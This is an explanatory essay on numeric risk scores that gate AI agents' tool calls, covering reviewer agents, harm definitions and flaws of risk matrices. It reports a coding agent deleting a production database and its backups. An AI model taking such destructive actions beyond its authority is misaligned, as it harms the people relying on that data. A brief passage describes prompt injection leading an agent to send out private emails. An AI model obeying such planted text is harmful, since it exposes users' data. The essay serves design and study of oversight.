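# Specifying harm and irreversibility in numeric risk scores for AI agent actions

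## What a risk score for an agent's action does

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps, choosing each step itself and using tools to act. A tool is a function that the surrounding software makes available to the model, such as searching a database, editing a file, sending an email, or issuing a refund. To use a tool, the model writes a request with the tool's name and arguments (details such as a recipient or an amount), and ordinary software carries it out. Each such operation is called an *action*, or tool call.

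Between an agent's request for an action and its execution, developers add a check called a *gate*. The gate allows the action, blocks it, or escalates it, usually to a person who decides. Many gates use a *risk score*, a number that the software assigns to the proposed action and compares with a threshold.

Four actions by an agent that does odd jobs for an online shop will serve as examples throughout. The agent edits a file of product descriptions, and the system keeps a copy of the old version. It refunds a customer's payment. It emails the full customer list to someone outside the company. It deletes a storage volume, which is rented disk space that may hold anything from old test data to the shop's only order database. Any of these actions could be what the owner wants or a mistake.

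### From request to decision

In the refund example, the agent submits a request to send $400 back to the buyer of a particular order. The gate intercepts the request, and a scorer (a lookup table, a formula or another language model) returns a risk score. If the score is below the threshold, the refund goes through and the agent carries on. If it is above the threshold, the gate either refuses the request or holds it until someone at the shop has looked at it.

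*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) includes a simple scorer. A language model receives the tool's name, shortened arguments and a few extracted features, and returns a risk level, a score between 0 and 1, and a reason. The prompt sets the levels by score: low up to 0.3, medium up to 0.6, high up to 0.85, and critical above that.

OpenAI built a risk-score threshold into an experimental feature of Codex, its coding agent. Under *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, the code change that introduced the feature, a second agent reviews requests that would otherwise interrupt the user. Codex approves a request automatically only if its risk score is below 80. If the reviewer times out or returns malformed output, Codex does not approve the request. OpenAI recommends this behavior, called failing closed, to developers who build their own gates.

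Some gates use the score only to choose between refusing an action and asking the user. In *NEXUS* (2026), a safety layer for tool-using agents, fixed rules do most of the detecting. When exactly one critical rule fires, the score determines whether the software blocks the plan or asks the user to decide.

The check has to come before the action because some actions can't be undone. An agent can reconsider and correct a wrong answer, but *POLAR* (2026), which proposes another such gate, argues that further reasoning can't repair an irreversible mistake that has already reached the outside world.

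A gate can also work without a number. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the released Codex feature, describes much the same loop and mentions no score. The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated area with limited permissions. When it requests an action that would cross the sandbox boundary, a reviewer agent gets a compact transcript and the exact request, then approves or denies it with a reason. After a denial, the working agent must find a materially safer route or stop and ask the user. The reviewer can also approve a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough, according to OpenAI's account of its own use of Codex.

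### Why designers want one number

The obvious alternative to using a risk score is to ask a person to approve every action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how people responded to approval requests. Some Codex users switched to a mode with no enforced restrictions. A sizable minority inside OpenAI wrote permission rules so broad that they allowed any command starting with "python". Others approved requests without understanding them.

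In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI, 720 would have interrupted someone. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of these and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, so only three ended with a question to the user. These figures don't measure how many accidents occurred. In synthetic cases where an agent oversteps by moving data it should not move, weakening security or doing something irreversible, the reviewer denied 90.3 percent of the actions.

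So software has to sort the actions instead of a person, and a number is convenient to sort by. Scoring can also be fast when part of the score is prepared in advance. *SafeToolBench* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pairs a test set of 1,200 risky instructions with a scoring method in which a language model rates every tool once, ahead of time. When the agent later proposes a call, the software looks up the tool's part of the score in a database.

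A number is also easy to audit. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) decide which tools an agent may see, one step before a gate would apply. They rate each tool's risk as low, medium or high and give each level a fixed penalty. They publish all the labels so that readers can find and contest any they disagree with.

Xia and colleagues also use the same cutoff of 10 for tools as different as bank transfers, medical records and air conditioners, so an owner who wants more caution has only one number to change. This is probably the biggest attraction of a single score, but it rests on the large assumption that a 9 means the same thing for a bank transfer as for an air conditioner.

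### What the number leaves out

The shop's owner cares about *harm*, which is roughly how much worse off an action leaves someone than they would otherwise have been. (Making "otherwise" precise takes a formal account of harm.) Nobody can measure harm before the action runs, so the gate relies on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in its place. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises developers to rate each tool low, medium or high by factors such as write access, reversibility, account permissions and financial impact. Write access is easy to check, and tools that have it can do more damage than tools that do not, but it is not the same as harm, since an agent needs it even to fix a typo.

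In many of these systems, the levels and the weight of each factor are *hand-set*, meaning that a person chose them by judgment instead of estimating them from data on outcomes. *NEXUS* is a partial exception. It fits a statistical model to nine features of an agent's plan, including its length, its cost and whether it has irreversible steps, and uses a separate part of the data to pick the thresholds. But the data were 428 synthetic cases, so this score isn't based on records of real damage either.

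Iyer and Babu set their penalties by hand: 0 for low risk, 1 for medium and 4 for high. They justify 4 as the smallest whole number that makes one high-risk step outweigh two medium ones, but 3 would already do that. They also say that the exact value matters less than the order and a wide enough gap. This makes the penalties close to an *ordinal scale*, which gives only an order, so sums, products and differences of its values have no fixed meaning. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, for example, because they don't show how far apart the runners were. Iyer and Babu's method still adds the penalties. Moving a file is medium risk and deleting one is high, so moving five files scores 5 and deleting one scores 4. The five moves score higher only because the high-risk penalty is set at 4.

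Merging different considerations into one score also hides which of them raised it. Iyer and Babu's high level covers tools that are irreversible, have effects outsiders can observe, or transfer value. Three of the shop's four actions, the refund, the email and the deletion, fall in this level. A sensible owner would cap the refund amount, check the email's recipient, and make a fresh backup before deleting anything, but a penalty of 4 doesn't show which of these precautions an action needs.

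Adding more considerations does not help with this. Xia and colleagues use nine, in the formula

S = U + max(T + C).

U is the sum of four scores for the user's instruction: how sensitive its data are, how harmful it is, how urgent it is, and how often it calls tools. T is the sum of three scores for the tool, and C is the sum of two scores for the particular call. The maximum selects the riskiest call in the plan. Irreversibility is covered by "type of operation", one of the three tool scores, so it is added to the same total as urgency. A rushed request and a permanent deletion can both push S past 10, with the same result. With GPT-4o as the scorer, the method flagged 83.0 percent of instructions that involve several applications and 80.7 percent of those that involve one. However, every instruction in the test set is risky, so the result doesn't show how many harmless requests the same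 cutoff would flag.

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) gives a still smaller example. It grades agents after the fact rather than deciding whether their actions may proceed. Its scale runs from 3 for no risk down to 0 for likely severe risk. "Likely mild" and "possible severe" risks both score 1, although many people would routinely accept the first but never the second.

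### The tool and the call

A risk score can apply to a tool in general or to a single call to it, and designers do not always distinguish the two. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) gives each tool a static score. A language model then combines the scores of the tools that a request needs. If the combined score exceeds a threshold, the request goes to a human security officer.

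A static score gives every call of a tool the same risk, even when the arguments make one call far more dangerous than another. Emailing a colleague about lunch and emailing the customer list to an outsider, for example, use the same tool. When Xia and colleagues dropped the two call-specific scores and lowered the cutoff to 9 to compensate, detection fell from 83.0 to 76.6 percent on the multi-application instructions and from 80.7 to 65.7 percent on the others. The full method also missed some cases, including an instruction to set an air conditioner to 0 degrees from 11 p.m. to 8 a.m., where the danger comes from the temperature chosen rather than the tool.

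A call's arguments are not enough to determine its risk either, because the same call can have different effects in different circumstances. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's supplier attach four yes-or-no hints. These indicate whether the tool only reads, whether it is destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. The protocol's maintainers concede that hints on one tool cannot determine its risk. The risk of an email search tool, for example, depends on what else the agent can do and read. If the agent can also send data out, and it reads a web page containing an attacker's instructions, it could search for private emails and send them to the attacker.

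In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, along with its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, reports a 30-hour outage. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the cloud provider, Railway, let a single call erase a volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data. If the backups had been stored elsewhere, PocketOS could have restored from them after the same call.

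Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway later recovered the files and broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. Whether the deletion was final depended on where the backups were, what the provider still held, and who was trying to restore the data, since Railway could restore what PocketOS could not. A scorer that works from the tool's name and arguments does not have this information.

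### Severity and irreversibility

PocketOS had a very bad week but eventually got its data back, which illustrates the difference between severity and irreversibility. *Severity* is how bad an outcome is, whether or not anyone can repair it. An action is *irreversible* for a given person or system if that party can neither restore what was there before nor arrange an acceptable substitute. The two are easy to confuse because the accidents people remember tend to have both. OpenAI's guide groups them together, recommending human oversight for actions that are "sensitive, irreversible, or have high stakes".

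Harm and irreversibility can each occur without the other. Publishing a correct report harms no one, but it is irreversible because nobody can make its readers forget it. Switching off a hospital's booking system for an hour is reversible, since a restart brings back every record, but the harm is severe because patients may go without care during that hour, and the restart can't undo that.

| Action | What can the responsible party get back? | How bad could a mistake be? |
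|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that has a saved copy | The old text, in full | Usually slight, though a wrong price could cost a day's sales |
| Refund a payment | Not the transfer itself, but the shop can ask the buyer to pay again | About the amount of the refund |
| Email the customer list to an outsider | Nothing, once the outsider has it | Serious, for the customers as well as the shop |
| Delete a storage volume | Everything or nothing, depending on backups | Anything from trivial to the end of the business |
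| Publish a correct report | Nothing | No harm |
| Switch off a hospital's booking system for an hour | The system, in full | Severe |

Some recent designs treat recovery as a separate question. *CoAgent* (2026), a system that lets several agents work on the same data, requires each tool to save whatever an undo will need before it acts, because a deleted database can't be rebuilt from the delete command. It treats external emails and payments as irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into reversibility classes and keeps reversibility separate from severity, noting that an action can do serious harm before any compensating action takes effect.

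*L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents, records whether the software can undo each kind of operation and separately assigns the operation a risk tier. Writing a file gets the low tier "tame" because the software can restore the old contents. Pushing code to a remote server is also tame, although nobody can undo it, because the agent's permission lists the servers it may reach. The two operations share a tier for unrelated reasons, so the tier alone doesn't show whether a mistake can be undone.

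Anyone who uses a risk score to gate an agent's actions has to decide what the score should stand for, and whether irreversibility should raise the score or be recorded separately, with its own rules.

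## What the number should measure: definitions of harm

Under the *counterfactual comparative account*, the predominant definition of harm in philosophy, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off without it. The comparison is with what would have happened otherwise, not with how things stood before the action. Suppose the shop's agent refunds $400 to a buyer whose bank was about to reverse the payment anyway. The shop has $400 less than before, but the refund didn't harm the owner, because the shop would have lost the money without it.

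*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns that definition into a formula for calculating harm in the simplest case, one action that affects one person. The formula needs three inputs. The *utility* of an outcome is a number for how good it is for that person. The *default action* is the baseline for comparison. It can be doing nothing, but for judging a negligent doctor, the natural baseline is standard care. The *causal model* is a set of equations that give the outcome from the action and from background factors the action doesn't change, such as a patient's allergies.

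The equations make it possible to work out what would have happened. The analyst infers from the actual outcome which background factors were probably present, keeps those factors fixed, swaps the action for the default action, and runs the equations again. The harm done by action a with outcome y is then

h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)).

Here ā is the default action, and the sum runs over the outcomes y* that it could have led to. P(y* | a, y) is the probability of each one, given the actual action a and outcome y, and U is the person's utility. The maximum counts only the cases in which the default action would have turned out better, so a gain in one case never cancels a loss in another.

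A gate needs a figure before the action runs. *Expected harm* is the average of h over the outcomes that the action might have, weighted by their probabilities. Swapping the two utilities in the formula gives expected benefit. Richens and colleagues prove that

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = expected benefit − expected harm,

where E[U | a] is the expected utility of action a. The expected utility of an action is therefore a net figure. Two actions can have the same one even if the first harms nobody and the second harms some people while helping more.

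### Two treatments with equal results

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Either way, 80 percent of patients survive, yet doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

In this example's causal model, a patient's outcome depends on three independent facts. Half of all patients are robust enough to recover without treatment, 40 percent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 percent are allergic to treatment 2. A patient on treatment 1 dies only if she is resistant and not robust, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. She would also have died untreated, so the treatment's expected harm is zero. Treatment 2 kills every allergic patient. Half of them are robust and would have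 lived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

| Per 100 patients | Survive | Would have died untreated, but live | Would have lived untreated, but die | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 40 | 10 | 30 |

A score computed from survival rates is the same for both treatments. A larger trial wouldn't distinguish the treatments, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

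The same problem limits the harm figure. The table's count of 10 deaths depends on the assumption that allergy and robustness are independent. Treatment 2 would harm nobody if only frail patients were allergic, and 20 in 100 if only robust patients were. A trial would show 80 percent survival in each case, so the designer has to get the causal assumption from somewhere else, such as knowledge of how the allergy works.

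### Scores computed from predicted outcomes

Many risk scores estimate what an action will lead to and how bad that would be. Richens and colleagues call such a measure *factual*, meaning that it is the expected value of some function J of the action, the circumstances and the outcome that actually occurs. Because J may depend on the action, a factual measure can still favour treatment 1 if the designer penalises a death under treatment 2 more than a death under treatment 1. Their main theorem is about whether fixes of this kind still work when conditions change.

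The theorem assumes that the person cares at least somewhat about outcomes, in the sense that for any two of the actions in question, she prefers the best outcome of one to the worst outcome of the other. It also assumes a default action and at least two alternatives to it. The way actions lead to outcomes may change, as when doctors start giving a drug to a new population. The agent may retrain after the change but must keep the same J. Under these assumptions, for every J there is some change after which a highest-scoring action is needlessly harmful, meaning that another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. An agent avoids needlessly harmful actions if it maximises utility minus λ times harm, for any λ above zero.

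Raising the score of every deletion because deletions have caused losses is the same kind of fix as the extra penalty for treatment 2. It may work well for the shop now but badly after the shop changes where it keeps its backups. But the theorem proves only that a damaging change exists, not that one is likely. It also concerns an agent that picks the best-scoring action, whereas a gate compares one proposed action with a threshold. The two-treatment example is a more direct warning for gates, because any two actions with the same predicted outcomes get the same score unless someone has thought to treat them differently.

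A penalty for uncertainty doesn't solve this either. In another of Richens and colleagues' examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and hand back the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty. The penalty counts market swings against the trade even though the assistant didn't cause them, and a large enough penalty makes the assistant cancel the investment.

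An assistant that penalises expected harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never cancels it. It makes the safe trade only if λ, the weight on harm, is above about 12, and below that it multiplies the investment by 20. The formula doesn't determine what λ should be. A large λ sometimes sacrifices little benefit. In a dose-response model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, a dose below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90 percent and the treatment effect by only 2 percent.

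### Preemption

The plain comparison gives the wrong answer when something else was about to cause the same loss. Suppose Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and Eve would have robbed him a moment later. Bob would have lost the clubs either way, so by this comparison Alice's theft is harmless. Philosophers call this *preemption*. The same problem would arise for the shop if the agent deleted the order database at noon and a faulty clean-up script would otherwise have deleted it at 12:05.

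Richens and colleagues deal with preemption by counting only some of the routes from an action to its result. Alice's theft takes Bob's clubs and also prevents Eve from stealing them. If the analyst ignores the effect on Eve and assumes she still does nothing, Bob would have kept his clubs had Alice not stolen them, so Alice harmed him. They call this *direct harm*, and they call harm measured over every route *total harm*.

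*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) builds the remedy into its definition of harm. Under this definition, an action harms someone if the outcome is worse for her than a *default utility*, a baseline level of well-being, and if taking that action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. The paper calls this *contrastive* causation because it compares both the action and the outcome with alternatives. To test for it, the analyst may hold some actual facts fixed while changing the action. If Eve's inaction is held fixed, Alice's theft is a cause of Bob's loss.

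They also define *strict harm*, which additionally requires that the alternative, with nothing held fixed, would have turned out at least as well as what actually happened. In one example, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. Staying on course would have injured him much more. If the default is that Bob stays unhurt, steering into the fence harmed him, but not strictly. Bob objects that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved around the obstacle. If the model includes alerting Bob as an option, and he is right that he would have avoided the obstacle, the car strictly harmed him. A gate's designer must also decide which options to include. Deleting a volume may look acceptable if the only alternative is running out of disk space, but not if the agent could have backed it up first.

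Beckers and colleagues criticise using selected routes because this lets an analyst tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply with two stories described by the same equations. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob and thereby stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Intuitively, Alice harms Bob in the first story but not in the second. Direct harm matches this intuition for the theft and total harm matches it for the shooting, so an analyst can't tell from the equations alone which to use.

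This reply seems right to me for risk scores as well, if the designer chooses before seeing the results.

An owner deciding whether to trust the agent wants to know the direct harm, since the faulty script doesn't excuse the deletion at noon. Total harm is the measure to use for estimating the day's losses.

### Failing to help

The plain comparison also does not distinguish harming people from failing to help them. In an example that Beckers and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the plain comparison Batman harmed him, which sounds wrong.

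Both accounts avoid this through their choice of baseline. Richens and colleagues treat keeping the clubs as the default action, so Batman does no harm by keeping them, because the action is being compared with itself. If Batman were a shop clerk and Robin had already paid, the default would be to hand the clubs over, and keeping them would be harmful. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility to that of having no clubs, unless Robin has reason to expect them. They make the same point about tipping. A waiter who gets no tip is worse off than the default in the United States, but not in a European country where nobody expects a tip.

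Each side has a counterexample to the other's baseline. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug to a patient, who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that a default action is only a point of comparison, and choosing it doesn't imply that it is harmless or morally right. Someone who wants to know the drug's effect should compare it with no drug.

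Their own counterexample adds a thief to the golf-club case. Alice decides not to give Bob her clubs, and Eve then robs him, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding a club. For Eve's robbery to count as harm, the default utility must be higher than Bob's utility after the robbery. But then Alice also harmed Bob merely by keeping her own clubs. This case is easier to handle with a default action, which can differ between people.

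Measuring harm against a default utility can also miss damage that someone later repairs. If Alice steals $1 from Bob and Eve then gives him $1, Bob ends up where he started. If that level is the default, the theft counts as harmless. The same reasoning would exclude most of the harm in the PocketOS case, because the provider eventually recovered the files, and would count only the outage and its effects. A designer who wants the deletion itself to count must measure its direct harm, before any recovery.

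The philosopher Ben Bradley concluded from puzzles like these that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that better-behaved concepts should replace it. One alternative is to drop the comparison and define harm as causing pain, injury, disability or death. Richens and colleagues object that a thief who takes half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner, even though having half a jackpot isn't bad. Bradley's complaint matters less for a risk score than for a theory of ethics, because a designer can stipulate one meaning and publish it. But neither account includes a general method for choosing the baseline.

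### Degrees of harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *Quantifying Harm*, extend the causal account from whether an action did harm to how much. If o is the actual outcome, o′ is the outcome in the comparison, u is utility and d is the default utility, the harm is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)).

The analyst calculates this for every alternative that passes the causal test and takes the largest value. Because of the minimum, missing out on something above the default, or on something that no alternative would have provided, doesn't count as harm. Suppose a waiter would normally get a $20 tip, but the customer has only $5. Tipping $5 does no harm, and tipping $1 does $4 of harm. If the customer has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm, although the waiter would still prefer $30.

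Changing the default can reverse a decision. In another example from *Quantifying Harm*, medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery either cures her, for a utility of 1, or kills her, for a utility of 0. Suppose surgery has a 1 percent risk of death. If the default is full health, medication causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery has an expected harm of 0.01, so surgery is less harmful. If she has long been used to her condition and the default is 0.5, medication causes no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.005, so medication is less harmful.

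The two accounts also disagree about the treatments for the deadly disease. Beckers and colleagues find that treatment 1 harms 16 percent of patients and treatment 2 harms 20 percent, whereas Richens and colleagues find 0 and 10 percent. The 16 percent fits a comparison with treatment 2, because 20 in 100 patients die on treatment 1 and 16 of them would have survived on treatment 2. The 20 percent is everyone treatment 2 kills, apparently including patients the disease would have killed anyway, as in preemption.

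Richens and colleagues object that this compares each patient's treatment with the best one for that patient, which nobody could have known in advance. Doctors normally call a drug harmful if it does worse than no treatment, and less effective if it does worse than another drug. Richens and colleagues accept that the stricter comparison suits a doctor who could have known which treatment was best. It would also suit an agent that could have checked for backups but didn't.

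The causal account is harder to compute, because the analyst may have to check every alternative action and every set of facts to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues expect real models of harm to be small enough for this, while Richens and colleagues point out that even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions. The check would probably be feasible for a gate that compares a tool call with three or four alternatives.

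### One refund, four baselines

The shop's $400 refund shows how much these choices matter. The figures below are invented and treat utility as money. The buyer accepts a refusal in every row except the second.

| What happens otherwise | Harm to the shop if the agent pays $400 | Harm to the buyer if the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| No refund | $400 | $0 |
| No refund, but the buyer's bank reverses the payment and charges the shop $15 | $0, and a benefit of $15 | $0 |
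| A partial refund of $250, under the shop's policy | $150 | $250 |
| A full refund, which the shop owes the buyer | $0 | $400 |

The default action is the same in the top two rows, but the harm differs because only one of the two causal models includes the bank.

The right-hand column matters for any gate that blocks actions. If the baseline is that the agent does nothing, blocking a request never counts as harm because the result is the same as the baseline, and a gate that blocks everything gets a perfect score. To count the harm of wrongly blocking a refund, a designer has to compare the result with what the buyer was owed. Measures of irreversibility need a baseline too, for similar reasons.

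### Adding up harm over people

Richens and colleagues' formula measures harm to only one person, but emailing the customer list to an outsider affects thousands. *Quantifying Harm* argues that adding up each person's expected harm, the obvious way to extend the formula, can give inappropriate answers even when everyone agrees on the harm to each person.

Suppose the list has 50,000 names. On a scale where 1 is a ruined life, the leak brings each customer some extra spam, a harm of 0.0001, for a total of 5. Suppose another email reveals one customer's new address to a violent former partner, with a harm of 1 to her and none to anyone else. Simple addition makes the spam five times worse, which most people would reject. Lowering the 0.0001 doesn't solve the problem, because any figure above zero gives the same result with a long enough list. The account of causation doesn't help either, since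 it is clear in both cases who caused what.

Adding up harms also assumes that a unit of harm to one person equals a unit to another, and it ignores who the victims are. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The totals are equal, but most people would feel differently about the two policies if the victims of one all came from a poor minority and the victims of the other were effectively random.

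A policy that is certain to harm one particular person has the same expected total harm as one that gives each of 1,000 people a 1-in-1,000 chance of the same harm, but many people find the first worse because it singles out a victim. *Quantifying Harm* discusses work by Heidari and colleagues, who propose transforming each probability with a weighting function before computing the total.

The result depends on the function. If it turns 0.001 into 0.003, the spread-out risk scores 3 and the certain victim scores 1, which is the opposite of the common intuition. If it rounds 0.001 to zero, the spread-out risk disappears from the total. Beckers and colleagues note that people overweight small probabilities in some cases and ignore them in others, so observed behaviour can't settle which weights a gate should use. A modest precaution is to report the largest harm to any one person next to the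 total, so that readers can tell whether the total includes a serious harm or only many trivial ones.

### What an agent's behaviour reveals about the harm it expects

Watching an agent avoid damage for months may not tell a designer whether it has a good idea of what is harmful. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) reports a proof that the harm an AI expects from its decisions can't be inferred from its behaviour alone. The proof assumes that the agent acts on some internal model of the world, and that an outside observer sees only its decisions, the circumstances and the results.

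Different internal models can fit the same record. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned their effects correctly for its current patients. It then meets patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues write down two models that agree on everything seen so far. In one model, their equations imply that treatment 1 succeeds for 80 percent of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20 percent. In the other, treatment 1 succeeds for 40 percent and treatment 0 for 80 percent. The record can't show which model the AI has, so nobody can tell which treatment it will choose.

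Estimates of harm have the same weakness as the predictions of decisions in this example, because both depend on what would have happened under another action. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can sometimes use an agent's behaviour to rule out certain decisions in a new setting. But a clean record doesn't show that the agent expects its next action to be harmless, and a gate needs its own causal model to estimate harm.

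### What the designer has to fix

A harm number is meaningful only if its designer specifies whose welfare it covers, which baseline and causal model it uses, and how it combines harm to different people. For deleting the shop's storage volume, a usable definition might be the expected loss in dollars to the shop and to its customers, compared with leaving the volume in place for a week. The causal model would include where the backups are, how long the provider keeps deleted data, and whether a scheduled job would delete the volume anyway. Losses would be totaled within each group, and the largest loss to any single customer would be reported separately.

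Software can look up some of this, such as the location of the backups. The owner has to decide whether customers' losses count, and whether they count as much as the shop's. The definition of harm changes what the score means, even for the same tool call. If the score covers only the owner's welfare, deleting customers' order histories may score as low harm until the customers complain. If the baseline is backing up first, deleting without a backup scores badly even when the disk is nearly full.

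## Levels, weights and caps set by hand

Estimating expected loss in dollars takes work, so designers often rate each consideration on a short scale and combine the ratings with a rule of their own. The combined score can be wrong even if every rating is fair and nobody is trying to manipulate the score.

### Risk matrices

A *risk matrix* is a grid with probability along one side and severity along the other. An assessor picks a level for each, and the colour of the cell gives the priority, with green for low, yellow for medium and red for high. Organisations use these grids for work as varied as highway construction and terrorism risk analysis.

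Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells one of Cox's examples, based on the matrix in a US military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably belong in the highest frequency level. An ounce counts as negligible, so the first leak gets a medium rating, while 10 pounds counts as marginal or critical, so the second gets a high one. Yet the first machine spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

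Redrawing the grid reduces such errors but can't remove them. Cox compares each cell's colour with the quantitative risk, which is probability times severity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) goes through the argument, which starts from three conditions that a sensible matrix should meet.

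*Weak consistency* means that every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green one. *Betweenness* means that a small rise in probability and severity can't move a risk directly from green to red. *Consistent colouring* ideally means that equal risks always have the same colour, but no grid can achieve that, because lines of equal risk curve downwards across the grid while cell edges are vertical or horizontal. Cox therefore requires it only of the red and green cells.

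Weak consistency means that a red cell and a green cell can't share an edge. If they did, the line of equal risk through the middle of that edge would slope down through both cells, leaving part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it. Some green risks would then be larger than some red ones. By similar steps, Cox proves that the left column and bottom row must be all green, and that the column and row next to them can't contain red. A three-by-three matrix in three colours can satisfy all the conditions in only one way, with five green cells, three yellow cells and a red cell in the top right corner.

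Even that matrix misranks risks. Suppose severity is the share of the shop's value that a mistake would destroy, and the levels change at one third and two thirds. An action with a 30 percent chance of destroying 95 percent of the shop is green, although its expected loss is 28.5 percent of the shop. An action with a 35 percent chance of destroying 35 percent is yellow, with an expected loss of about 12 percent. A gate that allowed green actions and held yellow ones would allow the action with the larger expected loss and hold the other.

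Cox also found that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when probability falls as severity rises. Suppose a grid divides probability and severity into low and high at 50 percent, and rates a risk low if both are low and medium if only one is high. Suppose the two add up to 75 percent for every risk on a list. A 40 percent chance of losing 35 percent of the shop is rated low, and its expected loss is 14 percent. A 10 percent chance of losing 65 percent is rated medium, and its expected loss is 6.5 percent. Every medium risk on the list has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so tossing a coin would rank them better. Eight to Late notes that it is quite common for probability to fall as severity rises. An agent that makes many trivial slips and very few disastrous ones would fit this pattern.

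Cox also says that the colours in a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many published matrices don't meet his conditions. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, reports that most of the papers in one review had matrices with inconsistent colours, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that risk matrices have many limitations but values them for prompting discussion, keeping a workshop on track and presenting complex data concisely. These benefits depend on having people in the room who can object to a silly rating, and there are none when a gate looks up a level and immediately acts on it.

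### Arithmetic on labels

Designers who want a number instead of a colour usually give each level a code, then add or multiply the codes. In another example from Krisper, a car leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. The car gets 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, which multiply to 6. The plane gets 4 for impact and 1 for frequency, which multiply to 4. Over a year the plane loses 200 litres and the car loses 26. (Krisper puts the car's loss at about 100 litres, but half a litre a week comes to 26.)

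The ranking depends on the designer's choice of numbers for the levels. Krisper lists several common ways to number a scale, including one that doubles at each level. If the impact levels are numbered 1, 2, 4 and 8, the plane scores 8 and the car still scores 6. If the frequency numbers double as well, both score 8. All three versions keep the levels in the same order, and an ordinal scale fixes only their order. Krisper points out that nobody would multiply the words "high risk" by "low severity", but the same operation looks reasonable once the words are replaced by 3 and 1.

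Adding codes can be legitimate in one case, when each level stands for ten times as much as the level below it. The codes then work like logarithms, so adding them amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. But every scale must grow at the same rate. Krisper warns about mixing a scale with equal steps and one with tenfold steps, because moving up one level then adds the same amount to the total whether the real risk has grown slightly or tenfold.

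### Four reversible steps against one irreversible step

Iyer and Babu's penalties of 0, 1 and 4 form part of a method called Risk-Aware Causal Gating. The software looks for the sequence of tool calls that reaches the agent's goal with the lowest score, where

score = number of steps + λ × sum of the penalties.

The weight λ controls how much risk matters relative to length, and it defaults to 2. A low-risk step therefore counts as 1, a medium-risk step as 3 and a high-risk step as 9.

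Iyer and Babu set these penalties so that the software would never choose a single irreversible action over a short chain of reversible ones. It still can, because four medium steps have a total penalty of 12 and one high step has a penalty of 9. Suppose the shop's agent needs to free disk space and can either move four folders elsewhere or delete the storage volume. If the owner has authorised deletions, the software chooses to delete. The tool for moving files is then not available to the agent, because the software shows it only the next tool on the chosen path. If the owner has not authorised deletions, the software withholds the delete tool and offers a step that could obtain the authorisation.

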